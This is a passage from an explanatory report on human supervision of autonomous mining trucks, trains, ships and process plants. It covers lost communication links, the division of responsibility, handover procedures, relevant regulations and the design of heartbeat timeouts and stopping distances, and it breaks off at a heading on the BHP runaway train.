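# Trust and accountability in the supervision of autonomous industrial systems

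## What supervising autonomous industrial machines involves

An autonomous industrial machine does a job such as hauling ore, drilling blast holes or pulling a train with nobody at its controls. A supervisor (mines mostly say "controller") watches and directs it from a control room, sometimes on the site and sometimes more than a thousand kilometres away, and usually looks after several machines at once. The operating company is the organisation that runs the machines, and the field crew are the people who work near them or go out to recover them. The supervisor learns about a machine only through the link, which is the communication path between the machine and the control room, or from somebody in the field with a radio.

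Supervising machines from a distance raises three questions: how people lose track of a machine, who is responsible for keeping the link and its information reliable, and what makes staff and companies report such failures honestly or hide them. People have lost track of a machine when they no longer know its position, its task, its identity or who may move it, even if nobody has noticed. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is easy to hide, so some organisations adopt a just culture, a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes and reserves punishment for reckless or deliberate acts.

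### How many machines there are

Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, introduced the first commercial system for driverless haul trucks in 2008, according to Canadian Mining Journal. In April 2026 it commissioned its 1,000th truck of the largest class, a 290-tonne model at Barrick's Nevada Gold Mines, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). Some fleets consist of converted trucks, such as the 78 at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia reported in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

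The number of autonomous haul trucks has grown faster than forecast. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper by Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), reported 1,070 worldwide in 2022 and cited a forecast of just over 1,800 by the end of 2025. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the number at 5,684 in July 2026. The two totals are not quite comparable, because GlobalData includes trucks that are ready for autonomy but may still have drivers. China accounts for most of the rise. Mining Technology, using GlobalData's figures, reported that China had 562 trucks in 2024 and 2,090 a year later. It now has 3,843, about two thirds of the world's fleet. The best public evidence on how people supervise these trucks comes from Australia, however, and Chinese mines may staff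 their control rooms differently.

The Centinela copper mine in Chile is an example of how quickly a single site plans to expand its autonomous fleet. Six autonomous trucks started work in its new Encuentro Sulfuros pit in February 2026, and the company planned to have 26 there during the year, according to International Mining's *Antofagasta PLC* (2026). A higher figure of 53 machines for the same pit includes shovels, support equipment and light vehicles. Centinela expects to run more than 100 autonomous machines across this pit and the older Esperanza Sur pit by 2027, Diario El Zonda reported.

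### An ordinary hour at a mine

Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto iron ore mine in Western Australia, has more than 50 driverless trucks, each able to carry 300 tonnes. The control room is in Perth, about 1,500 km to the south, and has roughly one supervisor for every 25 trucks, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*.

The central system assigns each truck a path using a mine model, which is a digital map of the roads, loading areas and dumps. People supply the map and the plan. At Esperanza Sur, which International Mining visited in April 2023, a mine chief in the pit decides the routes and a supervisor in Antofagasta enters them. About once every five loads, the shovel operator picks the spot where the next truck should stand, and the truck takes the most efficient route to it.

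The truck controls its own steering and speed on the road. Trucks share their intended routes, so one nearing an intersection can slow early to let another through without stopping. Lasers and radar at the front and rear detect obstacles, and a rock that has fallen from one truck can stop the next. The BBC's reporter also saw a couple of trucks stop just because the road was rough.

Restarting an autonomous truck is harder than stopping it. When a truck at Esperanza Sur has stopped for a stationary light vehicle, a pit patroller, one of the field crew, decides whether it may proceed. The mine's staff attribute this partly to the limits of the truck's software and partly to the limits of its sensors at close range.

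The field crew share the roads with the trucks under certain conditions. At Greater Nammuldi, a visiting vehicle must carry high-accuracy GPS. Its driver logs on before the gate, and a supervisor confirms by radio that the vehicle appears in the system, which then draws a virtual bubble around it. Trucks slow or stop to keep clear of the bubble. A touch screen in the cab shows the other vehicles nearby and each truck's permission line, the stretch of route it is about to take. Every vehicle also has a red emergency button that can stop the system. The crew also notice things that the control room has no instruments to detect. For example, when someone reports a wet ramp, a supervisor can slow the trucks.

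The supervisor has a bank of monitors showing maps, haul cycles, production figures and alarms, and can change a route, admit a vehicle to the autonomous zone, stop a machine, or make a truck tip its load when the automatic assignment has failed. Hancock Iron Ore's 2026 job advertisement *Mine Controller* also lists record-keeping and coordination with other departments, on twelve-hour shifts.

Supervising a driverless mining fleet is a busy job. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years, some with driverless fleets and some without. In those with driverless fleets, a task came up every few minutes, often in the middle of another. A second person, the "builder", helps to manage the mine model and takes some of the radio calls. Even so, of the 232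 tasks involved in running a fleet, the supervisor was directly responsible for 52 and no other role for more than 17. Some supervisors at on-site control rooms worked six hours or a whole shift without a break because nobody was free to relieve them. Chirgwin had done the job herself and acknowledged that this could bias her, so she checked her impressions against interviews and company audits. Her findings on workload agree with other interviews collected by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues.

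A truck's safe state is the condition it enters on a fault, normally stopped with the brakes applied. Its mode (autonomous, suspended or manual) determines who or what may move it. Modes matter because people act on what they believe the mode to be. In 2014 a technician riding in a truck to calibrate it accidentally switched it to manual, and 15 seconds later it climbed the bank of earth at the edge of the road.

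### Remote control, supervised autonomy and unsupervised autonomy

Under remote control, a person drives the machine through a screen, and it moves only on that person's commands. Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out the task while a person sets its goals, watches and can step in. Under unsupervised autonomy, nobody would be watching. Haul trucks are an example of supervised autonomy, and Chirgwin noted in 2021 that every control room still relied on people to run the technology. Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines but excludes purely remote-controlled ones and remote operations centres, where a growing share of supervisors work.

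Many machines switch between kinds of control within a single job. The supervisor of an underground loader fills the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to autonomous mode for the trip to the dump and back. With a semi-autonomous bulldozer, the supervisor makes the first push remotely, and the machine repeats it alone for up to 12 passes before the supervisor has to reconnect. One person may be responsible for four such dozers, and during the autonomous passes each is supervised only when somebody happens to look at it.

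Other industries differ from mines chiefly in what a machine can safely do when something goes wrong. A haul truck can usually stop, but a loaded train needs a long distance to do so and cannot steer around obstacles. Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains are 2.4 km long and pass over 42 public level crossings; staff in Perth set the route, and computers on the train and in the control centre take over once it is moving, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. In May 2024, one of the company's autonomous trains ran into the back of a broken-down train that workers were repairing, though they got clear in time. Trains are easier to locate than trucks, however, because they stay on a track.

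A ship that stops its engines drifts, and no field crew can drive to it at sea. Port machinery stays within a small site, and much of it runs on rails, such as the stackers and reclaimers that pile up ore and collect it again. Equipment in a process plant stays in place, so losing track of it means being wrong about a valve, a level or a temperature. Shutting down the plant may take many steps with their own hazards.

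### Four ways of losing track

The simplest way to lose supervision of a machine is to lose the communication link to it. Control systems commonly check for a heartbeat, a short message due at fixed intervals, and treat the link as lost if none arrives within a set time, called the timeout. On 12 November 2026, a driverless truck at Centinela left the road and went down a slope after its connection to the control system was interrupted. Nobody was hurt, and Diario El Zonda reported that investigators had not yet established whether the interruption caused the accident. People can also be hurt while restoring a lost link. This nearly happened in Western Australia, when two haul trucks that had lost communication moved as workers were boarding them.

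A link can also work perfectly but carry old or incorrect information, so that the displayed state, meaning what the control room's screens show about a machine, differs from its actual state. In May 2018, a mine in Western Australia incorrectly updated the boundary within which an autonomous drill could move. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were drilling by hand. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, and it stopped about 15 metres from the other rig. Later that year, a worker restarted a stalled autonomous truck to drive it up a ramp. The truck did not start broadcasting its position immediately, and the cab had no indicator to show this. It collided with a passing truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who describe both cases, point out that every component in the truck collision had worked as intended.

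In other cases the information is correct but nobody is looking at it. A 2019 collision in New South Wales is the clearest example. A trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers. The trainee had been watching one, then switched to another to find out why it had stopped pushing. Meanwhile, an excavator moved into the slot where the third dozer was working, which the site's procedure prohibited. The dozer reversed into the excavator, pushed it about a metre and a half sideways and kept hitting it as it continued towards its programmed coordinates. The dozer stopped after about 14 seconds. The excavator's driver was unhurt. Throughout, the trainee's workstation had shown the third dozer's camera views in a small side panel.

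Finally, each person may think that somebody else is supervising the machine. The risk is greatest at a handover, when authority over a machine passes between people, shifts, consoles or modes. Informal cover creates the same risk. Chirgwin saw colleagues take on a supervisor's fleet during breaks, on top of their own. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, some crews gave each supervisor three loaders, while others let any of the three people on shift control any loader. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues present this freedom as one reason why automation succeeded there, and they found no reports of injuries from autonomous loaders anywhere. Still, when three people share the loaders, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with a loader in trouble.

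These failures need different remedies. A better radio network would not have helped the trainee with three dozers. Some failures are also detected sooner than others. A lost link triggers a timeout, but the screens can look normal when a boundary is wrong or nobody is watching a dozer.

### The range of failures

Other things can go wrong besides losing track. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues list 16 types of failure that automation can introduce in a mine.

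| Type of failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Software shortcomings | An update brings in a flaw that testing did not reveal |
| Communication technology disruption | The network drops out |
| Cyber security breach | An intruder gets into the control network |
| Unauthorised access to autonomous zones | A vehicle without tracking equipment drives in unescorted |
| Loss of manual skills | People who seldom operate a machine by hand get worse at it |
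| Over-trust | A driver crosses in front of a truck, sure that it will brake |
| Input errors | Somebody enters a wrong boundary or forgets to lock an area |
| Inadvertent mode changes | Somebody switches a machine to manual without meaning to |
| Complex interactions | Every part works as designed and a collision follows anyway |
| Sensor limitations | The sensors miss something that matters |
| Lack of system awareness of environment | A truck keeps its speed on a wet ramp and slides |
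| Loss of situation awareness | A driver or supervisor misjudges where a machine is going |
| Distributed situation awareness challenges | Several people each hold part of the picture and nobody joins the parts |
| Communication difficulties | Radio, telephone and callers in person compete for one supervisor |
| Workload | The supervisor has more to do than anyone could attend to |
| Musculoskeletal injury risk factors | High screens and constant mouse work strain the body |

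Some types are much more common than others. The researchers reviewed 53 summaries of haul-truck incidents from 2010 to 2021, published by Western Australia's mining regulator. In 18 of them, someone driving an ordinary vehicle got into the path of an autonomous truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. Another ten involved a loss of traction on wet roads. Over-trust was harder to identify. In one near miss, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres from a braking truck, and its driver neither stopped nor reported it. The researchers thought the driver was probably relying on the truck to stop. If so, the driver lacked calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine only as much as its reliability in the situation justifies.

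None of this makes driverless trucks more dangerous than the ones they replace. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent over a four-year period spanning their introduction, and Rio Tinto has reported a tenth as many near-miss collisions at its autonomous sites as at its manual ones. But these figures come from the companies' own records, and the regulator's summaries also rely on what companies report. If a supervisor lost track of a truck for ten minutes but found it before it hit anything, the incident would probably appear in neither.

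## Deciding who is responsible for the machine, the connection and the record of its state

An autonomous truck has no driver to notice when its radio fails, so the operating company must assign that job to a person or to the truck itself before work begins. Someone also has to keep the map current, make sure the screens are accurate and decide who may walk up to the truck. On a driverless site, up to five parties share this work: the manufacturer, the network provider (sometimes an outside telecommunications company), the operating company, the supervisor and the field crew.

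### Assigning the duties

Western Australia's code of practice, which the Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote with mining companies and manufacturers, gives one set of responsibilities to those who design, supply and install an autonomous system and another to those who use it. The suppliers specify how the system should perform, which risks remain and what the mine's own components must achieve. The mine then audits those components, including its radios, servers, positioning equipment and Wi-Fi, against the suppliers' requirements. An outside company that runs the network fits neither group neatly. The parties may divide the work differently, but they should all agree on the division and define it.

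Each duty in an agreement between companies still has to be assigned to a particular person. "Maintaining the network" is too vague, because a technician may start repairing an outage without anyone telling the supervisor. It helps to split each duty into detecting a fault, acting on it, telling the others and recording it. The operating company then names one owner for each part, by post and shift, and checks that this person has the information, authority and time to do it. Before anyone signs, each party separately lists the duties it believes it owns. Comparing the lists shows any duties that have two owners or none.

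The table shows a workable way to divide responsibility at a mine with driverless trucks. Each row has one overall owner, and the other entries describe the help the owner needs. The last column is a judgement based on known incidents and working arrangements, not a count.

| Duty | Manufacturer | Network provider | Operating company | Supervisor | Field crew | Two holders or none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
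| Machine's behaviour | Owner: designs it and states its limits | – | Keeps within the limits, approves changes | Stops a machine that behaves oddly | Reports odd behaviour | Two: after a change of settings, each company expects the other to test it |
| Network | States what signal the machine needs | Runs and repairs it, reports outages | Owner: tests coverage wherever machines work | Acts on lost-link alarms | Reports dead spots | None: nobody tests coverage on a new road |
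| Map | Supplies the software | – | Owner: surveys the ground, approves each change | Enters or checks changes | Compares the map with the ground | Two: the planner and the supervisor each rely on the other's check |
| Displayed state | Puts the time on every message | Delivers messages promptly | Owner: decides when the screen must mark data as old | Treats old data as unknown | Confirms the actual state on site | None: every part works, but nobody compares the screen with the machine |
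| Permission to enter the area | Supplies tracking and access controls | – | Writes the entry rule | Owner: admits people and confirms that they have left | Asks, waits for an answer, reports leaving | Two: the control room and a manager in the pit can both admit a vehicle |
| Authority to override | Limits what a remote command can do | – | Names who may override what | Owner: gives or refuses the command | Can stop a machine at any time and veto a restart nearby | Two: at a restart, each believes the other has checked for people |

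When two people are responsible for the same task, each may leave it to the other, which can be as bad as having no one responsible. At Esperanza Sur, for example, the mine chief who chose a route and the supervisor who entered it could both miss an error if each assumed that the other had checked the entry against the ground. The code lists failure to update survey plans among the human errors a mine should plan for. The list of risks includes failing to record changes to a work area before switching it between manual and autonomous operation.

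The operating company should be responsible for the connection even when another company runs the network. A provider might promise that the network will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The network can meet that average even if trucks lose the signal every day on one ramp, and only the operating company knows which roads the trucks will use next week. The code therefore recommends considering delay, lost data packets, backup equipment and the time a machine takes to switch between radio cells, as well as bandwidth.

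Duties can also shift after work has begun, without anyone deciding to change them. A software update may add an alarm that no one has the job of answering, and a new contractor may not know what the old one did. Under the code, the mine should approve any change to the system's design or configuration beforehand, test it afterwards and keep a log. That approval is a good time to review the table.

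### Should the machine or a person notice a lost link?

A supervisor is badly placed to notice that a truck has stopped sending messages. Unless the system monitors the link, the screen shows nothing new when it fails, and the truck's icon may stay where the last message put it. Supervisors have other work to do, but even if one with 25 trucks, as at Greater Nammuldi, did nothing except look at each in turn for two seconds, a full round would take 50 seconds. A truck travelling at 40 km/h would cover about 550 metres in that time.

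Even a supervisor who notices the failure immediately may be unable to stop the truck, because the command has to travel over the link that has failed. This is the strongest reason for having the truck detect the failure and stop itself. A timer on the truck can do this without the link or anyone's attention. It restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives, and if it reaches the timeout, the truck brakes. With a timeout of two seconds, the same truck would travel about 22 metres before it began to brake.

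The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets design requirements for machines sold there, requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. It also requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders remotely. Western Australia's code recommends controls that keep an autonomous operation at least as safe as a conventional one even when communications fail. A mine that relied on somebody noticing the failure would struggle to show it met this standard.

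Automatic stops have drawbacks. If every short gap in the radio signal halts a truck, production suffers and people have to go out and restart it, which has its own dangers. Staff may then ask for a longer timeout, which lets a truck travel further without supervision. Stopping may also be the wrong response for a ship, or for a train on a level crossing. These drawbacks come from a particular timeout or from stopping as the response, so a ship can still use the same kind of timer to detect the silence and then do something other than stop its engines.

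More seriously, the timer detects only a loss of signal. A heartbeat would not have revealed the wrong boundary that let the autonomous drill approach a manual rig in 2018. A truck that has lost its link cannot send the control room a warning, so the control room needs its own timer for each machine, to raise an alarm and mark the displayed state as old. Someone has to test both timers, for instance by cutting the link to a truck in an empty area and checking that the truck stops and the alarm sounds.

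A named manager is responsible for the length of the timeout and approves any change to it, because production staff have a reason to want it longer. The supervisor is responsible for the response to the alarm, which means treating the truck's position as unknown, keeping people away from where it might be, telling the field crew and recording the time. The supervisor also decides when the truck may restart, after the field crew have confirmed that nobody is near it, and the truck should not restart just because the signal has returned.

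Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, offer a test for whether such a duty is fair. They hold that people have meaningful control of a system only if they understand how it makes decisions and can intervene effectively. Their chapter is conceptual, and the idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, so it is not evidence of how much a supervisor can handle. Still, it gives the operating company a good reason not to hold a supervisor responsible when a machine stops reporting and no screen shows it. The same reasoning is also relevant to blame after an accident.

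### Handing over authority

The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests procedures for "checking, clearing and acknowledging the transition" between autonomous and other modes, but does not specify the steps. The procedure below specifies them and also suits handovers between shifts and consoles. It resembles the spoken exchange that pilots use to pass control of an aircraft.

1. The outgoing supervisor prepares a list of the machines, with each one's position, task, mode and link condition. The list also shows who is in the area and which alarms are still open. If someone is restarting or recovering a machine, that job finishes first or gets its own handover.
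2. The outgoing supervisor makes an offer that identifies the machines and the authority that will pass. Offering "the north pit" is too loose if a truck has just left it.
3. The incoming supervisor accepts or refuses, naming the same machines. A nod does not count, and neither does silence.
4. The incoming supervisor reads back the position, task, mode and restrictions from their own screen. Reading from the outgoing supervisor's list would only repeat its mistakes. The outgoing supervisor corrects any difference.
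5. Both confirm the mode. If people are near the machine, one of the field crew also checks its mode indicator, the light or display that shows whether it is in autonomous or manual mode.
6. The incoming supervisor takes control at the console, and the system records the name and time. The outgoing supervisor stays until the new name appears.

The outgoing supervisor keeps authority until the last step is complete. If a call interrupts the exchange, the two supervisors start again from the offer.

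This procedure is meant to prevent each side from believing the other has control. Suppose a supervisor going on a break tells a colleague that truck 14 has been losing its signal. The supervisor means this as a request to take over the truck, but the colleague hears it as news. An alarm then sounds, and each leaves it to the other. Neither has disobeyed an instruction, and both would probably say afterwards that the handover had been clear. A spoken acceptance would have exposed the misunderstanding in a few seconds.

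Responsibility can also become unclear when a machine changes mode. A technician may climb into a truck believing that the control room has released it to manual, while the supervisor believes that the technician is still waiting outside. Two people may also both think they have control and send conflicting commands. Part of the remedy is technical. Under the European Union's rules for remote controls, each control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls. A control room can extend this by showing one supervisor's name beside each machine and accepting commands only from that person's console, with an emergency stop available to everyone.

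Reading back a fleet of 25 trucks at 20 seconds each would take more than eight minutes, and tired staff at the end of a twelve-hour shift would soon start skipping steps. A sensible compromise is to agree on the number of trucks, then read back individually only those that are stopped, in manual mode, near people or having link problems. This depends on the list of exceptions being right. Where any of several supervisors may control any loader, as in some crews at Northparkes, each person should claim a loader by name before giving it an order.

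### What the rules require

A court may treat Western Australia's code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how to control it, but the code is not strictly binding, and a mine can use another method that is at least as safe. The code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations, and its division of duties between suppliers and mines is a recommendation. The code does not cover remote control rooms such as Rio Tinto's in Perth.

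The code's legal basis is also dated, since the code was written in 2015 and refers to a 1994 Act. WorkSafe Western Australia, the state's workplace safety regulator, still cited that Act on its page for the code after an update in February 2025. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a government listing for businesses, presents the code as help in meeting current work health and safety law. The binding duty now comes from the state's 2022 mining regulations. They require the company in charge of a mine to set up a safety management system before mining begins, according to Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022). The table of responsibilities would fit into that system.

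The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is more specific about the machine. The EU adopted it in 2023, with the new rules due to apply from January 2027. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a "supervisory function" that sends the supervisor information and alerts, and the machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The manufacturer therefore has some legal responsibility for the machine state displayed to the supervisor.

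Under the same provision, the function may allow a supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. It may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This is a sensible safeguard for restarts, and Western Australia's code lists restarting a machine remotely without adequate awareness of its surroundings as a risk. Read literally, however, the condition also covers stopping, although a supervisor may most need to stop a machine when its cameras have failed. The provision also doesn't permit changing a truck's route or making it tip its load, which mine supervisors do now, unless those commands count as part of some other system.

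A supervisory function can be active while nobody is watching, because a machine could receive every signal it needs from an unattended console. The European Union defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance through a device, which allows the supervisor to look away. Only the operating company can prevent the console from being left unattended, through its staffing and handovers.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between providers, the companies that develop them, and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them and, where necessary, override or stop them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using such a system to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

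Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act will apply directly to machinery, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into a part of the Act where only a few other provisions apply. In principle this spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of AI Act provisions that these requirements must reflect covers the section containing Article 14 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but it omits Article 26.

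By August 2028, companies that build machines with high-risk AI should have to make human oversight possible, but the planned machinery rules contain no duty to assign that oversight to a competent person with authority. General workplace-safety law may require much the same thing, less explicitly. Articles 14 and 26 will apply directly to AI on a separate list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, after the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. That list includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, so some process plants will have a clearer duty than a mine. The European Union also exempts most systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly.

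In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships. Under the code, the master, the officer in command, keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 that would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

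The master should be on the ship if crew or other people are aboard, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. The national maritime authority may treat the remote operations centre, a control room on shore, as directly associated with the ship's bridge and as part of its machinery space. The authority may also consider seafarers' training and watchkeeping standards when setting requirements for the centre's staff.

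Naming a master settles who is responsible for the ship, but someone still has to monitor the connection. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reports that crew responsible for managing these ships, on board or remote, should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it. In Britain, the *RO Role Descriptor*, which defines the job of a remote operator on shore, allows the master to be one of several people doing that job. The *RO Competency Tables* require candidates to correctly identify a ship's mode and explain the duties of everyone involved in remote operations. The same test could be useful for supervisors in mines.

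### Asking who owns the link

The simplest check is for an auditor to pick a machine at random and ask who is responsible for its link at that moment. The auditor asks the supervisor, one of the field crew near the machine and whoever is on call for the network, each separately. All three should name the same person, and that person should agree. An answer is wrong if it names a department, such as IT, or someone whose shift has ended. The person responsible should also know when the last heartbeat arrived, which mode the machine is in and what to do if the link fails now.

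The auditor should choose the time at random as well, without announcing it, and include nights, meal breaks and shift changes. One correct answer proves little, because if machines have no clear owner 5 per cent of the time, it takes 59 independent checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. At one check per twelve-hour shift, that takes about a month. When a check fails, the supervisor on duty should say aloud that they are taking responsibility for the machine, or stop it, before looking for the reason.

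## Deciding what a machine does when its connection fails

Before an autonomous truck starts work, someone has to decide how long it may travel without a message from the control room and what it does when that time runs out. They also need to know how long the truck can safely stay in the state it ends up in. In 2018, a BHP ore train in Western Australia braked to a halt as designed when a cable on it came apart, but an hour later most of its brakes released and it ran away.

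### Heartbeats, watchdogs and permissions that expire

The control system typically sends each truck a heartbeat about every half second to restart the truck's onboard timer. The truck also sends heartbeats back, because a radio can fail in only one direction. A truck with a faulty transmitter may receive every message while the control room receives nothing.

A heartbeat should carry a serial number and the time it was sent. Some networks store messages during an outage and deliver them afterwards, and without these details a batch of old heartbeats would keep restarting the timer. The truck should accept a heartbeat only if it comes from the right sender, arrives in the right order and was sent recently enough.

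Heartbeats don't help if the truck's own computer freezes, because a frozen program can neither time the gap between heartbeats nor apply the brakes. The remedy is a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that the program must reset every fraction of a second. If the resets stop, the watchdog puts the machine into its safe state. A known mistake is to put the reset in a small routine that keeps running after the rest of the program has stopped, so the watchdog never times out. Heartbeats have the same weakness if the program that sends them keeps running after the program that directs traffic has crashed.

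Designers can make a machine stop when its connection fails by giving it permission to move that expires unless renewed. For example, the control system might allow a truck to use the next 200 metres of road for the next three seconds, and renew the permission only after checking that the road is still free. If the link fails, the traffic program crashes or the renewal arrives late, the permission expires and the truck brakes without needing a stop command.

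The expiry time also lets the control room work out how far a silent truck could have gone. It must keep that stretch of road closed to everyone else until the permission has expired and the truck has had time to stop, with some allowance for differences between the two clocks. The truck will then be standing somewhere on the road, so the road must stay closed until someone has found the truck.

Permissions still depend on correct information. With a wrong boundary in the map, a control system would simply go on renewing the permission.

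### How far the truck travels after the last message

The distance a truck covers between the last valid message and standstill is

d = v(T + t) + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, T the timeout, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the rate at which they slow it. The truck travels at full speed for T + t seconds, which gives the first term. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second.

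Suppose, for illustration, that a truck travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) should receive a heartbeat every 0.5 seconds. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow it at 2 m/s². Whatever the timeout, the truck travels about 7 metres before the brakes act and 48 metres while braking. Each missed heartbeat allowed before it reacts adds about 7 metres, so it stops within about 69 metres if it reacts after two missed heartbeats, 76 metres after three and 83 metres after four.

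It is better to set the timeout after the operating company has decided how much clear road the truck can count on without the link. Suppose this is 100 metres. On level ground, the formula allows a timeout of about 3.2 seconds, or six missed heartbeats. On a downhill ramp with a 10 per cent slope, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of the braking. The braking distance roughly doubles to 94 metres, and the formula gives a negative timeout. No timeout is short enough, so the truck has to go more slowly. At 40 km/h, the same ramp allows about three seconds.

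Speed therefore matters more than the timeout in many places. On level ground, a truck travelling at 40 km/h that waits for four missed heartbeats stops in 59 metres, 10 metres less than a truck travelling at 50 km/h that waits for two.

Rain can make the calculation invalid. If a wet surface cut the braking to 1 m/s² on level ground, a truck going down the 10 per cent ramp would hardly slow. The calculation should therefore use the worst surface on which the mine lets trucks run.

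The formula also assumes that the truck stays on the road. With a timeout of three heartbeats, the truck in the example takes almost nine seconds to stop after the last message, and it may reach a bend in that time. It must therefore keep steering along its stored route until it stops.

### Why false stops are hard to predict

A short timeout reduces how far a truck travels before stopping when its connection fails, but it causes more false stops, where the truck halts because of a brief gap in a working link. The simplest estimate assumes that each message loss is independent. A truck that should receive a heartbeat every half second should receive 172,800 a day. If the network loses 1 per cent of them, the chance that any two in a row are lost is one in 10,000, which gives about 17 false stops a day. Waiting for a third missed heartbeat cuts the number to 0.17 a day, or about one every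 six days. Waiting for a fourth cuts it to 0.0017 a day, or one every 19 months. On these figures, waiting for four missed heartbeats eliminates almost all false stops but adds 14 metres of travel.

This estimate is much too optimistic because real radio losses come in bursts. A truck may pass behind a pit wall, or another truck may park between it and the mast, and whatever blocked one message is usually still there half a second later. The last column of the table shows the result if the average loss stays at 1 per cent but the message after a lost one has a 50 per cent chance of being lost too.

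| Missed heartbeats before stopping | Timeout | Stopping distance | False stops per truck per day, independent losses | False stops per truck per day, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 s | 69 m | 17 | about 430 |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 76 m | 0.17 | about 220 |
| 4 | 2.0 s | 83 m | 0.0017 | about 110 |

No mine would accept a truck that stopped 110 times a day, and real bursts don't follow such a simple rule. But the comparison shows that average loss is a poor predictor of false stops. Waiting for four missed heartbeats instead of two cuts false stops by a factor of 10,000 when losses are independent, but only by a factor of four with these bursts. If the network instead lost its 1 per cent in ten-second outages, there would be about 86 of them a day, and each would stop the truck under any of the three settings.

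Before choosing a timeout, the operating company should record how long connection gaps last and where they happen, over several weeks and on every road. Many short gaps spread across the site are a reason for a slightly longer timeout, if the stopping distance allows it. Long gaps at one bend call for another mast or a lower speed limit there. A second radio path also helps if it doesn't share a mast or a power supply with the first. If it does, one failure can cut both paths and stop every truck in the area at once.

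Designers can also require confirmation before a machine reacts. On BHP's trains, a wagon's brake controller that loses the signal from the lead locomotive sends a warning to the devices around it. A device applies the emergency brakes when it receives more than one warning within five seconds, so a single faulty controller cannot stop a train nearly three kilometres long.

### Stopping, finishing, reaching a refuge or carrying on

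When the timeout runs out, a machine can stop at once, finish its current segment, go to a refuge (a place chosen in advance where it can stand safely), or continue with limits, such as a lower speed.

| Response | What the machine needs without the link | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Brakes, and steering until it stands still | Haul roads with good grip | It blocks a junction or slides on a ramp |
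| Finish the segment | A stored route that nobody else can enter | Intersections, level crossings, short ramps | It meets a vehicle that only the control room knew about |
| Go to a refuge | A reserved place to stop and a reliable position | Steep or narrow roads, shipping channels | The fault that cut the link has also upset its navigation |
| Continue with limits | Its own detection of hazards, or local control of a process | Open water, process plants, tunnels closed to people | It carries on for hours with nobody able to correct it |

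Stopping at once is usually the best default for a haul truck that loses its connection. If it keeps going, it no longer receives the other trucks' routes or the virtual bubbles around visiting vehicles, and must rely on only its lasers and radar. It can finish a segment safely only if the control system has already reserved the whole segment for it and keeps it reserved after the link fails.

Stopping is also the easiest response for the field crew to predict. People who come across a silent truck on a ramp need to know whether it might move, and they cannot tell when the answer depends on its place on the map and how many seconds have passed since it lost its connection. A mine can set a different response for an intersection or a steep ramp, but each exception is one more thing for people to remember and one more possible error in the map.

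In some industries, stopping is dangerous. A ship that stops can drift, and it loses most of its steering because the rudder needs water flowing past it. In open water, it may be safer for the ship to keep a slow, steady course under its own collision-avoidance system. In a narrow channel, it might head for an anchorage agreed on before the voyage, if it can still determine its position.

Process plants usually have controllers beside the equipment that go on regulating temperature and flow when the control room loses contact. Shutting everything down could cause an accident, because some chemical reactions give off heat and the vessel would keep getting hotter if the cooling pumps stopped. Engineers therefore decide which things should stop and which must keep running, and choose a failure position for each valve. For example, springs might close the valve that admits the ingredients and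 open the one that admits cooling water.

A train or truck on a gradient is safe only while something holds it in place. The BHP accident happened because the brakes holding the train had a time limit.

### The BHP runaway

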